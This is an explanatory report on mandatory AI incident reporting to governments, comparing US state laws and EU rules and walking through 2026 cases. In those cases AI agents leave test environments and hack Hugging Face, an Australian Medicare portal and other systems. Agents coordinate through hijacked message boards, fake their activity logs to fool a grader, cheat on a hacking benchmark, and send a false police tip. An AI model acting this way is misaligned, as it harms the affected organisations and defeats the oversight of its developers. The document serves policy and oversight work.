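# Mandatory reporting of AI incidents and catastrophic-risk information to governments

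## What do governments need to be told about AI risk, and why?

Mandatory reporting laws for AI risk require companies that build AI systems to tell a government body when one of their systems has caused serious harm, or what they know about harm it could cause. The laws apply mainly to frontier developers, the few companies (including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta) that train the most capable general-purpose models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed such laws. Airlines, nuclear operators and drug makers have had similar duties for decades, but nearly all of these duties are new for AI developers, and people still disagree about exactly what developers should report.

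In 2026, Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model went to the State Department's website and used the real form instead. It submitted 20 unfinished visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and reported no compromise of its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, as Hoefer recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

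### Events, and what a developer knows before any event

The visa applications were an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) gives the example of a system that makes a political deepfake for a user, which social media platforms take down before it spreads.

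US federal agencies use a narrower term, "control incident", for cases like the visa forms. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, defines it as a significant action by an AI agent that nobody instructed and that compromises the limits or oversight its operator imposed. (The three agencies cover technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity; "super intelligence" is the current administration's word for all AI.) An ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system, while a control incident originates from an AI system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network. If an attacker tricked the agent into acting, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not a control incident.

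The other kind of information is catastrophic-risk information, meaning what a developer knows about possible mass harm before any has occurred. For example, a developer may know from its own tests that a model can find unknown flaws in software, or that it gives useful help with a dangerous pathogen, months before anyone misuses it. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) listed what governments might be told. The list includes the results of safety evaluations and of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), evidence of dangerous capabilities, details of training runs still in progress, and descriptions of safeguards, including occasions when a company did not follow its own procedures. For biology, it even includes how much a model adds to what people can already do without AI.

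Wei and Heim place both kinds on one scale. A hazard is a property of the system, such as a dangerous capability. It becomes a situation when the system meets an environment where it could do harm, such as when the company releases the model to the public. Near misses come next, followed by harm events. The scale matters in practice because testing can reveal a hazard before anything goes wrong, while an incident shows up only after the system has acted. A government that hears only about incidents will therefore not learn about a dangerous model until it has hurt someone or come close.

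Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" rests mainly on harm that has already happened. California's definition also covers one kind of model deception that raises catastrophic risk, even if it has not yet harmed anyone.

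Event reports and risk information also differ in how a law can require them. An event report needs a trigger, the condition that makes the report compulsory, and a reporting clock, the time allowed between discovering or confirming the event and reporting it. California gives a developer 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. When the clock starts can matter as much as how long it runs. In another case that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. That was within days or a couple of weeks of discovery, but the police complained of a delay of roughly two months.

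There is no event from which to set a deadline for reporting risk information. Kolt and colleagues thought reporting could instead be tied to a fixed date, such as a set number of days before release, or to a threshold of capability or risk, though they considered the threshold harder to define.

### Why governments cannot simply watch

When a company releases a model, outsiders learn about it even without the company's help, because users complain, researchers test it, journalists write about it and rivals analyze it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that a developer's internal use of a model produces none of these signals. Internal use often comes before release. OpenAI, for example, spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), companies already run systems internally, sometimes for a long time before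 release, and may have commercial and strategic reasons never to release the best ones.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with AI researchers about what labs would do with models able to carry out AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and the answers are guesses about corporate behavior. But if they are even roughly right, outsiders will have the least access to the models most relevant to catastrophic risk.

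Release does not solve the problem either, because the developer or operator usually holds the logs. The State Department would presumably have seen some half-finished visa forms. But somebody had to read Anthropic's records to establish that a model had filed them and that it was supposed to be working on a practice copy.

Developers do not see every sign of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that the signs may lie with cloud providers, business partners or companies that build products on top of a model. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Some harms are spread so thinly that only the people affected could notice them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that each existing legal duty requires a single actor to report on what that actor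 controls, so nobody is responsible for describing a failure that involves several companies. A reporting duty on developers is hard to do without, but it will miss some incidents.

### What the reports are for

A government might want a report so it can limit harm that is still unfolding, which requires fast reporting. It might also want to help the whole industry avoid a repeat, which requires candid reporting, or to hold a company responsible, which requires publicity or penalties.

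The false police tip shows how these conflict. The Philadelphia police needed an immediate warning, even one without an explanation. Other developers would gain most from a frank account of why the company's monitoring missed the message for two months. But that account could be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to establish what the company knew and when, as Hoefer says of candid reports in general. A company that expects its report to be used in court has a reason to include less in it.

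Speed and candor are the easier pair to reconcile. Wei and Heim suggest phased reports for severe incidents, with a short notice soon after discovery and the findings of the investigation later. Candor and punishment are harder. Wei and Heim found that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare in practice, and they conclude that a government which wants both may have to build two. (They left emergency response out of their study because it calls for sharply different designs.)

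Kolt and colleagues also wanted reporting to help governments write sensible rules. Early drafts of the EU AI Act did not address foundation models, the broad class that includes today's chatbots and agents, because regulators had not anticipated them. For writing rules, test results may be more useful than incident reports because governments can receive them before harm occurs. However, Kolt and colleagues recognized that a company required to hand over its safety tests may decide to test less rigorously.

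### Seven design choices

A requirement that companies report incidents leaves most of the reporting system's design undecided. Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and identified seven choices that anyone designing one has to make.

| Dimension | Options | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning; accountability | Is the aim to prevent the next harm, or to make someone answer for the last one? |
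| Actors | Users, victims, other third parties, employees, companies, governments | Who files the report, and who receives it? |
| Type of incident | Safety; rights; security | Did the system harm people, property or the environment, did it violate someone's rights, or did an outsider exploit a weakness in it? |
| Level of risk materialization | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm event | How close has the danger come to actual harm? |
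| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | Does the law penalize silence? |
| Anonymity | Open; confidential; anonymous | Does everyone who sees the report know who filed it, or only a few trusted people, or nobody? |
| Post-reporting actions | Information sharing; public disclosure; audit; regulatory action | What does the recipient do next? |

The choices of goal, recipient and anonymity constrain one another. If the goal is learning, it helps to send reports to an agency that cannot fine anyone, because people will trust it more. If the goal is accountability, the recipient needs enforcement powers, and anonymous reports become a problem because investigators cannot ask the source follow-up questions.

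Type of incident may be the most awkward row for AI, although it looks the simplest, because one event can be both a safety and a security incident. Safety work aims to prevent a system from causing harm, while security work protects it from outside threats. When an agent breaks into another company's servers, its developer has a safety incident and the other company has a security incident. The two companies could report to different agencies, leaving each agency with only part of the information.

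Much early writing on AI incident reporting skipped questions about how reporting would work. Wei and Heim checked 30 articles that proposed or discussed reporting systems and found only three that covered all seven design dimensions they examined. Twenty-one did not discuss anonymity, 18 did not specify whether reporting should be compulsory, 14 left out what should happen after a report, and 13 did not fully specify who would report to whom.

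### Compulsory reports, voluntary channels and public databases

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes mandatory reporting from voluntary information sharing. Mandatory reports go one way, from a company to an authority, after a trigger. Voluntary sharing is looser and more continuous, with companies, researchers and officials exchanging what they have learned, often before an incident occurs. The Forum is an industry body whose member companies agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. So far they share it with each other, and in May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to include governments. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, according to its slides for a NIST workshop that month.

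The Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary reporting. It argues that a broad trigger for mandatory reports would bury the serious ones under trivial ones and make companies wary of sharing early warnings at all. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, which is a reason to discount its argument somewhat, but Wei and Heim also worry that too many reports could overwhelm the system. However, near misses offer a great deal of evidence. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that in health care they are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. They also doubt that AI companies in fierce competition will volunteer much. As of July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues knew of no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI.

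Public incident databases are a third category. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository take submissions from anyone, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collects reports from the news media. These databases have raised awareness and given researchers incidents to classify, but they depend on someone outside the company noticing harm. Kolt and colleagues observed in 2024 that the AI Incident Database, with more than 2,000 reports, tracked tangible harms from deployed systems and had comparatively little on catastrophic risks. Wei and Heim add that such databases often lack the technical detail needed to learn from a case, and that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society rather than the companies that have that detail.

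### From proposal to law

In 2023 several leading developers promised the US government that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations. President Biden's executive order of that year went further and required companies to hand over red-team results for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Researchers had meanwhile begun to consider how a lasting system might work. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (March 2024), Dixon and Frase found no concerted US policy effort to collect AI incidents. In Britain the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, urged the technology ministry to make sure it learned of new harms from incident reports rather than the news.

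*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* followed in April 2024, with two Google DeepMind staff among its ten authors. Under its proposal, companies would disclose commercially sensitive details of how they train their models only to government. They would share information about risks and safeguards with government, independent experts, and other developers that also reported. Kolt and colleagues suggested that companies could report voluntarily, with reports anonymized to protect their reputations, or that governments could require reporting by law, with penalties for false reports and legal protection (a "safe harbor") for those who report in good faith.

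As of July 2025, Wei and Heim counted only two jurisdictions with mandatory reporting rules for general-purpose AI. China required providers to report illegal content, and the EU had adopted a duty to report serious incidents but had not begun to apply it. California enacted a reporting law later that year. New York then adopted California's definition of a reportable event, dropping an earlier draft that would have tied reports to disasters on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds no duty to report serious incidents in eight of the twenty, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan.

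In late 2026 the US federal government was still working out how developers should report AI incidents. In October a White House task force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and assigned an official to design the disclosure process. NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance the same month that defines control incidents and near misses, but following it is voluntary.

Most of the laws are too new to judge by their results. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses national systems partly by whether they have an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, coverage of near misses, and an arrangement for passing information between institutions. It also checks whether officials have published any record since 2024 of receiving or handling a specific AI incident, the only one of these criteria that a government can't meet just by writing a rule.

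## What happened in the AI incidents of 2026, and how did governments find out?

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into other organizations' computer systems without permission. (An agent is a model that works through a long task on a computer, choosing its own steps.) Nearly all the known cases happened while a developer or one of its partners was training or testing a model. Many of the tests measured hacking ability. In these tests, the tester gives the model a practice target and, to see the most it can do, turns off the safeguards that would normally make it refuse.

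### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them hacking exercises in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and they looked for the answers online. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first public statement that they also used four accounts on other services. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

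Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It cut off the intruders on July 13, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. On July 16 the company announced that it had been attacked by an autonomous AI agent and had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

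On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate strange activity on its network. A day later, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. The two companies then realized they were probably investigating the same intruder. OpenAI said so publicly on July 21.

*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its role five days after Hugging Face's announcement. By OpenAI's own chronology, it did not know of its role for the first four of those days, and it confirmed it about a day after finding out.

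OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and using the internet when it should not have. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation in which agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 5, after the agents had overloaded the service, OpenAI took it offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found. OpenAI resumed cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

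OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board. The June responders had known about it eight days earlier. A law that requires a company to report what it has discovered must therefore specify whose knowledge counts. The June activity might also have been reportable on its own under the later federal definition of a control incident, which Hoefer notes applies even if nobody outside the developer is affected.

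OpenAI says the agents behaved this way because they were trying to cheat on a test they could not pass. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Most of the agents already had the correct answer. They kept going because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it, so the break-in did not improve their scores. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company called the episode as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developer intends) as of security.

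According to Fortune (2026), two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own report. OpenAI arguably had no duty to publish a report, since Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that US state laws covered the breach.

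### RubyGems and a German wiki

The next case was made public by outside researchers rather than OpenAI. On September 11 they reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, but that it could not confirm the rest. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, but a European Commission spokesperson said it had filed no formal report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on September 18.

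OpenAI's agents had also turned a German-language wiki into a message board. Outside researchers found that too. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that none of the existing monitoring had caught it. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case, but The Next Web cites the Commission as saying it had. Both may be right if OpenAI filed the report between the two articles.

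### Australia's Medicare statistics portal

In June OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on June 19, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. It retrieved some non-public data, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

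Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the chronology from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched the records of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, and by August 12 its security team had documented the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI told Services Australia 29 days later, on September 10, by emailing an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public.

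The agency then added its own delays. Its staff checked that inbox once a day, opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) cites Guardian reporting that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. OpenAI had made no announcement when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the breach on September 23.

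OpenAI apologized a few days later. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorization and that it should have handled its response better. According to Smalley and Greig, OpenAI said it had waited because it needed time to investigate and wanted to give the government a full account. It now says that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on October 6, and the company conceded there that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

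Wanting to get the facts right is a fair reason to delay a full report, but it doesn't do much to justify delaying a first notice. OpenAI's eventual email was five paragraphs long and offered the supporting evidence separately. If OpenAI had sent a short warning in August and its findings later, Services Australia would have had four more weeks to fix the hole. Wei and Heim recommend this kind of phased reporting for severe incidents.

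The agents also reached systems at two state agencies, Victoria's health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, according to Smalley and Greig. No outside rule set a threshold for disclosure, so OpenAI applied its own and decided that the episode at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare fell below it, because the access "seemed consistent with public access". But the tabled documents describe a failed attempt to get non-public data from the institute, which looks like a near miss.

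### Anthropic's models in other organizations' systems

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic said they happened because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Another model attacked a real company's website in four runs, and an internal research model attacked other outside systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

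Anthropic had found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did in a test). It used a quick search method to disclose fast, and the search missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, its staff found the missed transcripts, which included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, corrected the count and reported that a wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as serious. The company says it notified all the affected parties but does not say whether it told a government.

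Anthropic made the opposite choice from OpenAI's in Australia. It published an incomplete account and had to correct it six weeks later, which seems a small drawback of telling people sooner.

Anthropic's explanation for the models' behavior is only partly reassuring. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so by attacking whatever they found, the models were in a sense doing what they had been asked to do. But when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic judged the actions misaligned but narrow, because the models stuck to their exercises and did not try to hide what they had done. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment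 and alerts a human.

British government testers discovered a separate case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, which was AISI's standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published its findings on August 4. It did not need a report from the developer because it had run the test and held the records.

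### Gemini in three companies

Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, Indian Express, September 2026). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. At least two organizations, Google and the lab, could have reported the event, but neither told the public before then.

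### Visa forms and a false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes milder cases. In some, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In others, it submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It did not name the organizations, partly at their request, and described the real-world impact as minimal.

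One of the agencies was the State Department, which had received the unfinished visa applications. The model submitted one in May and 19 in August, and Anthropic told the department on October 8, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The next day, the White House task force demanded immediate disclosure.

The false police tip came from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it used a police tip form to claim it had seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. The Philadelphia police system flagged the July 18 tip as spam, and nobody investigated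 it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that Anthropic has now turned off live internet access for its internal tests. OpenAI made a similar change, and its research models now get stored copies of web pages.

### Where the time went

The table compares the cases. "Detection" means the date the developer recognized what its model had done, and "unknown" means the accounts cited here give no date. Where they give only a month, the table shows the delay as a range.

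| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to a government | Public disclosure | Delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 (victim: by July 13) | By July 16, from the victim; from OpenAI to the EU, date unknown | July 16 (victim); July 21 (OpenAI) | 9 days to detect, 1 more to disclose |
| OpenAI: RubyGems | May | Unknown | No formal EU report as of September 18 | September 11, by researchers | 15–19 weeks from event to disclosure |
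| OpenAI: Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 23, by the prime minister | Up to 54 days to detect, at least 29 more to notify |
| Anthropic: three cases in outside systems | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | July 30 | Unknown |
| Anthropic: fourth case | January | August | Unknown | September 9 | 6–8 months to detect, 9–39 more days to disclose |
| Anthropic: UK AISI test | Unknown | Unknown | Government testers found it; date unknown | August 4 | Unknown |
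| Google: three companies | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September | Nearly 2 months to disclose; starting point unclear |
| Anthropic: visa forms | May (1) and August (19) | Unknown | October 8 | October 9 | 19–23 weeks from the first form to notice, 5–10 weeks for the rest |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia tip | July 18 | Late September | Early October | October 9 | 9–11 weeks to detect, up to 18 more days to notify |

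Only four rows have dates for both the event and its detection: Hugging Face, the Medicare portal, Anthropic's January case and the Philadelphia tip. In all four, the developer took longer to discover the event than to tell anyone about it. Detection took roughly two-thirds of the 83 days before Services Australia heard about the Medicare portal breach, and more than three-quarters of the delay in the Philadelphia case.

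A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can shorten only the delay after discovery. If OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare breach within 15 days of discovering it, Services Australia would have heard by August 27, 69 days after the event instead of 83. A three-day limit would have reduced that to 57 days. Earlier notice is valuable when a government server is still vulnerable, but most of the delay would remain unless developers also had to look for incidents.

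Developers found five of the nine incidents in the table themselves when they reviewed their records. The other four came to light through a victim (Hugging Face), outside researchers (RubyGems), government testers (AISI) and a journalist's question (Gemini). If the German wiki incident is included, outsiders brought five of the ten to light. Outsiders also contributed to some of the developers' own discoveries. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review it began after the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic found its fourth case while preparing records for METR.

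Governments found out very little on their own. AISI caught Mythos 5 during a test that AISI itself was running. There is no sign that Services Australia, the State Department or the Philadelphia police realized that an AI agent had used their systems until the developer told them, although the police system did reject the false tip as spam.

The table includes only incidents that became known, so it cannot show how often they happen or which company has the most. Anthropic has five rows partly because it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found. The table probably also understates the delays, because incidents that take a long time to find may still be missing. If an incident from this autumn took as long to find as Anthropic's January case, it would not be found until the spring of 2027.

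## What must developers report under US state law?

Three US states have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents, but only California's was in force during the incidents of 2026. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers rewrote it in March 2026, largely to match California's wording. Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

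All three laws apply to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward that total. Large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, have extra duties, such as sending the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models.

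### The four reportable events

The three laws also share one definition of the event that a developer must report, the "critical safety incident". It covers four cases:

1. Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run it.)
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
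3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three require actual harm. The second requires it on a very large scale, because the laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack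 or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

This leaves out some events that a government would probably want to hear about. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report it under these laws until the theft led to an injury. (The whistleblower chapter of California's law has a slightly wider definition that includes property damage.) None of the laws defines "loss of control", and a model that escaped its developer's control and copied itself to outside servers would not be reportable on that basis alone unless the escape met the deception test.

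### Deadlines, recipients and fines

The details below come from SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the amending bill *S. 8828*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | All frontier developers | All frontier developers, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | All frontier developers |
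| Reporting clock | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Clock if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | Same | Same |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | Learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
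| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Required content | Date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use | Same | Date, why the event qualifies and a short plain description; the state's reporting form must also ask about internal use |
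| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests; the state may share reports with the legislature, the governor, federal government and state agencies | Exempt from public records requests; the office may share reports with other government bodies | Exempt from public records requests; sharing as in California |
| Maximum fine (large frontier developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
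| First annual summary | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

Governor Hochul proposed giving New York developers 15 days to report an incident, the same deadline as California's, and requiring a report only once an incident had definitely occurred. Legislative leaders negotiated the deadline down to 72 hours and added the "reasonable belief" standard, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

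The second change may matter more than the first. A California developer could argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident until its investigation has confirmed every part of the definition, which could take weeks. OpenAI said it delayed over the Medicare portal because it needed to investigate. In New York and Illinois, the reporting period starts as soon as the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if it is not certain. Because the required content is so short, a developer could file at that point and send an amended report later. All three laws allow amended reports, but none requires them.

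None of the laws specifies whose knowledge counts as the developer's, a problem that OpenAI's missed warnings exposed. They refer only to what "the frontier developer" discovers or learns. A lawyer could argue that the company knows something when the on-call engineer does, or only when a responsible manager does.

The 24-hour rule also applies only if an event already meets the definition of a *critical safety incident* and poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For example, if a developer learns that its agent has disabled safety equipment at a chemical plant and that people may die tonight, but nobody has been hurt yet, these laws do not require the developer to notify anyone unless there has already been catastrophic property damage or the deception test applies. Any sensible company would do so anyway, and other laws might require it, but the 24-hour rule should cover this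 kind of emergency.

The states can fine only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is always less than 0.2% of a company's annual revenue. Frontier developers below that threshold must also report, but they face no fine under any of the three laws if they don't. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect a fine.

Reporting deadlines do not make developers detect incidents sooner, but the state laws address detection indirectly. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and the state can fine them for not following it. Each developer writes its own framework, so a developer could commit to very little. From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of whether large developers comply with the framework rules.

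### Testing the definition on the Hugging Face breach

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody was injured and the financial loss was limited, so only the deception category could apply. In July, soon after OpenAI disclosed its role, Arnold and Llerena found it uncertain whether each element of that category was met. Some facts have come out since.

**Deception against the developer.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test using stolen answers. Arnold and Llerena thought this might be deception or might be a system using every available means to finish its task. They noted that nobody had said publicly whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR and Redwood Research published their findings in late August, and METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San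 Francisco news outlet.

The case for this element looks stronger now than it did in July. Faking logs is hard to call anything but deception. By OpenAI's account, the agents believed that a grader would check how they had reached their answers, and a grader that looks for cheating is arguably a kind of monitoring. A defender of OpenAI could still say that the agents faked the logs to satisfy the grader, not to subvert "controls or monitoring".

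**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.** The breach happened during an evaluation, but the exception covers only evaluations meant to elicit this sort of deception. OpenAI's exercises came from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures hacking skill in a controlled environment. The models had instructions to hack, but not to leave that environment, as KQED pointed out. Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met, and that seems the better reading. If all evaluations were exempt, the law would miss most of the known incidents of 2026, because they happened during training or testing.

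Arnold and Llerena thought **materially increased catastrophic risk** would be the hardest element to satisfy. Being able to hack on its own could let an AI system do more damage, but so could most improvements in capability. They also thought this breach was far from an event that injures dozens of people or destroys $1 billion in property.

However, the definition of catastrophic risk includes two kinds of conduct that the agents arguably engaged in: carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading their developer's control. Around 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. The breach did not cause damage on the scale in the definition, but the deception category does not require damage. It requires a demonstration of increased risk, without specifying the baseline. The breach probably demonstrated an increase relative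 to what OpenAI believed about its models in June, but it may not have done so relative to the risk from other models of similar ability.

All of these elements must be present together. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot tell whether they are without an investigation, and that incident reporting is meant to produce that kind of information.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local does not report which element he thought was missing. He spoke before METR published its findings about the faked logs. Cal OES's decision may not be final, because Attorney General Rob Bonta, the only official who can sue under the law, has announced his own investigation.

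The other cases look even less reportable. Mission Local writes that SB 53 did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or OpenAI's use of the German wiki. Anthropic found that its models had not tried to hide what they did in outside systems, which would rule out the deception category. The visa forms and the false police tip are not known to have hurt anyone. New York's and Illinois's shorter reporting deadlines would have made no difference in these cases, because a deadline applies only once there is a reportable incident.

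### What a report would have told California

Even if OpenAI had been required to report the event, it could have done so in a few sentences giving the date, the reason the event qualified, a brief description and the fact that it involved internal use. OpenAI had already told the public more than that by July 21.

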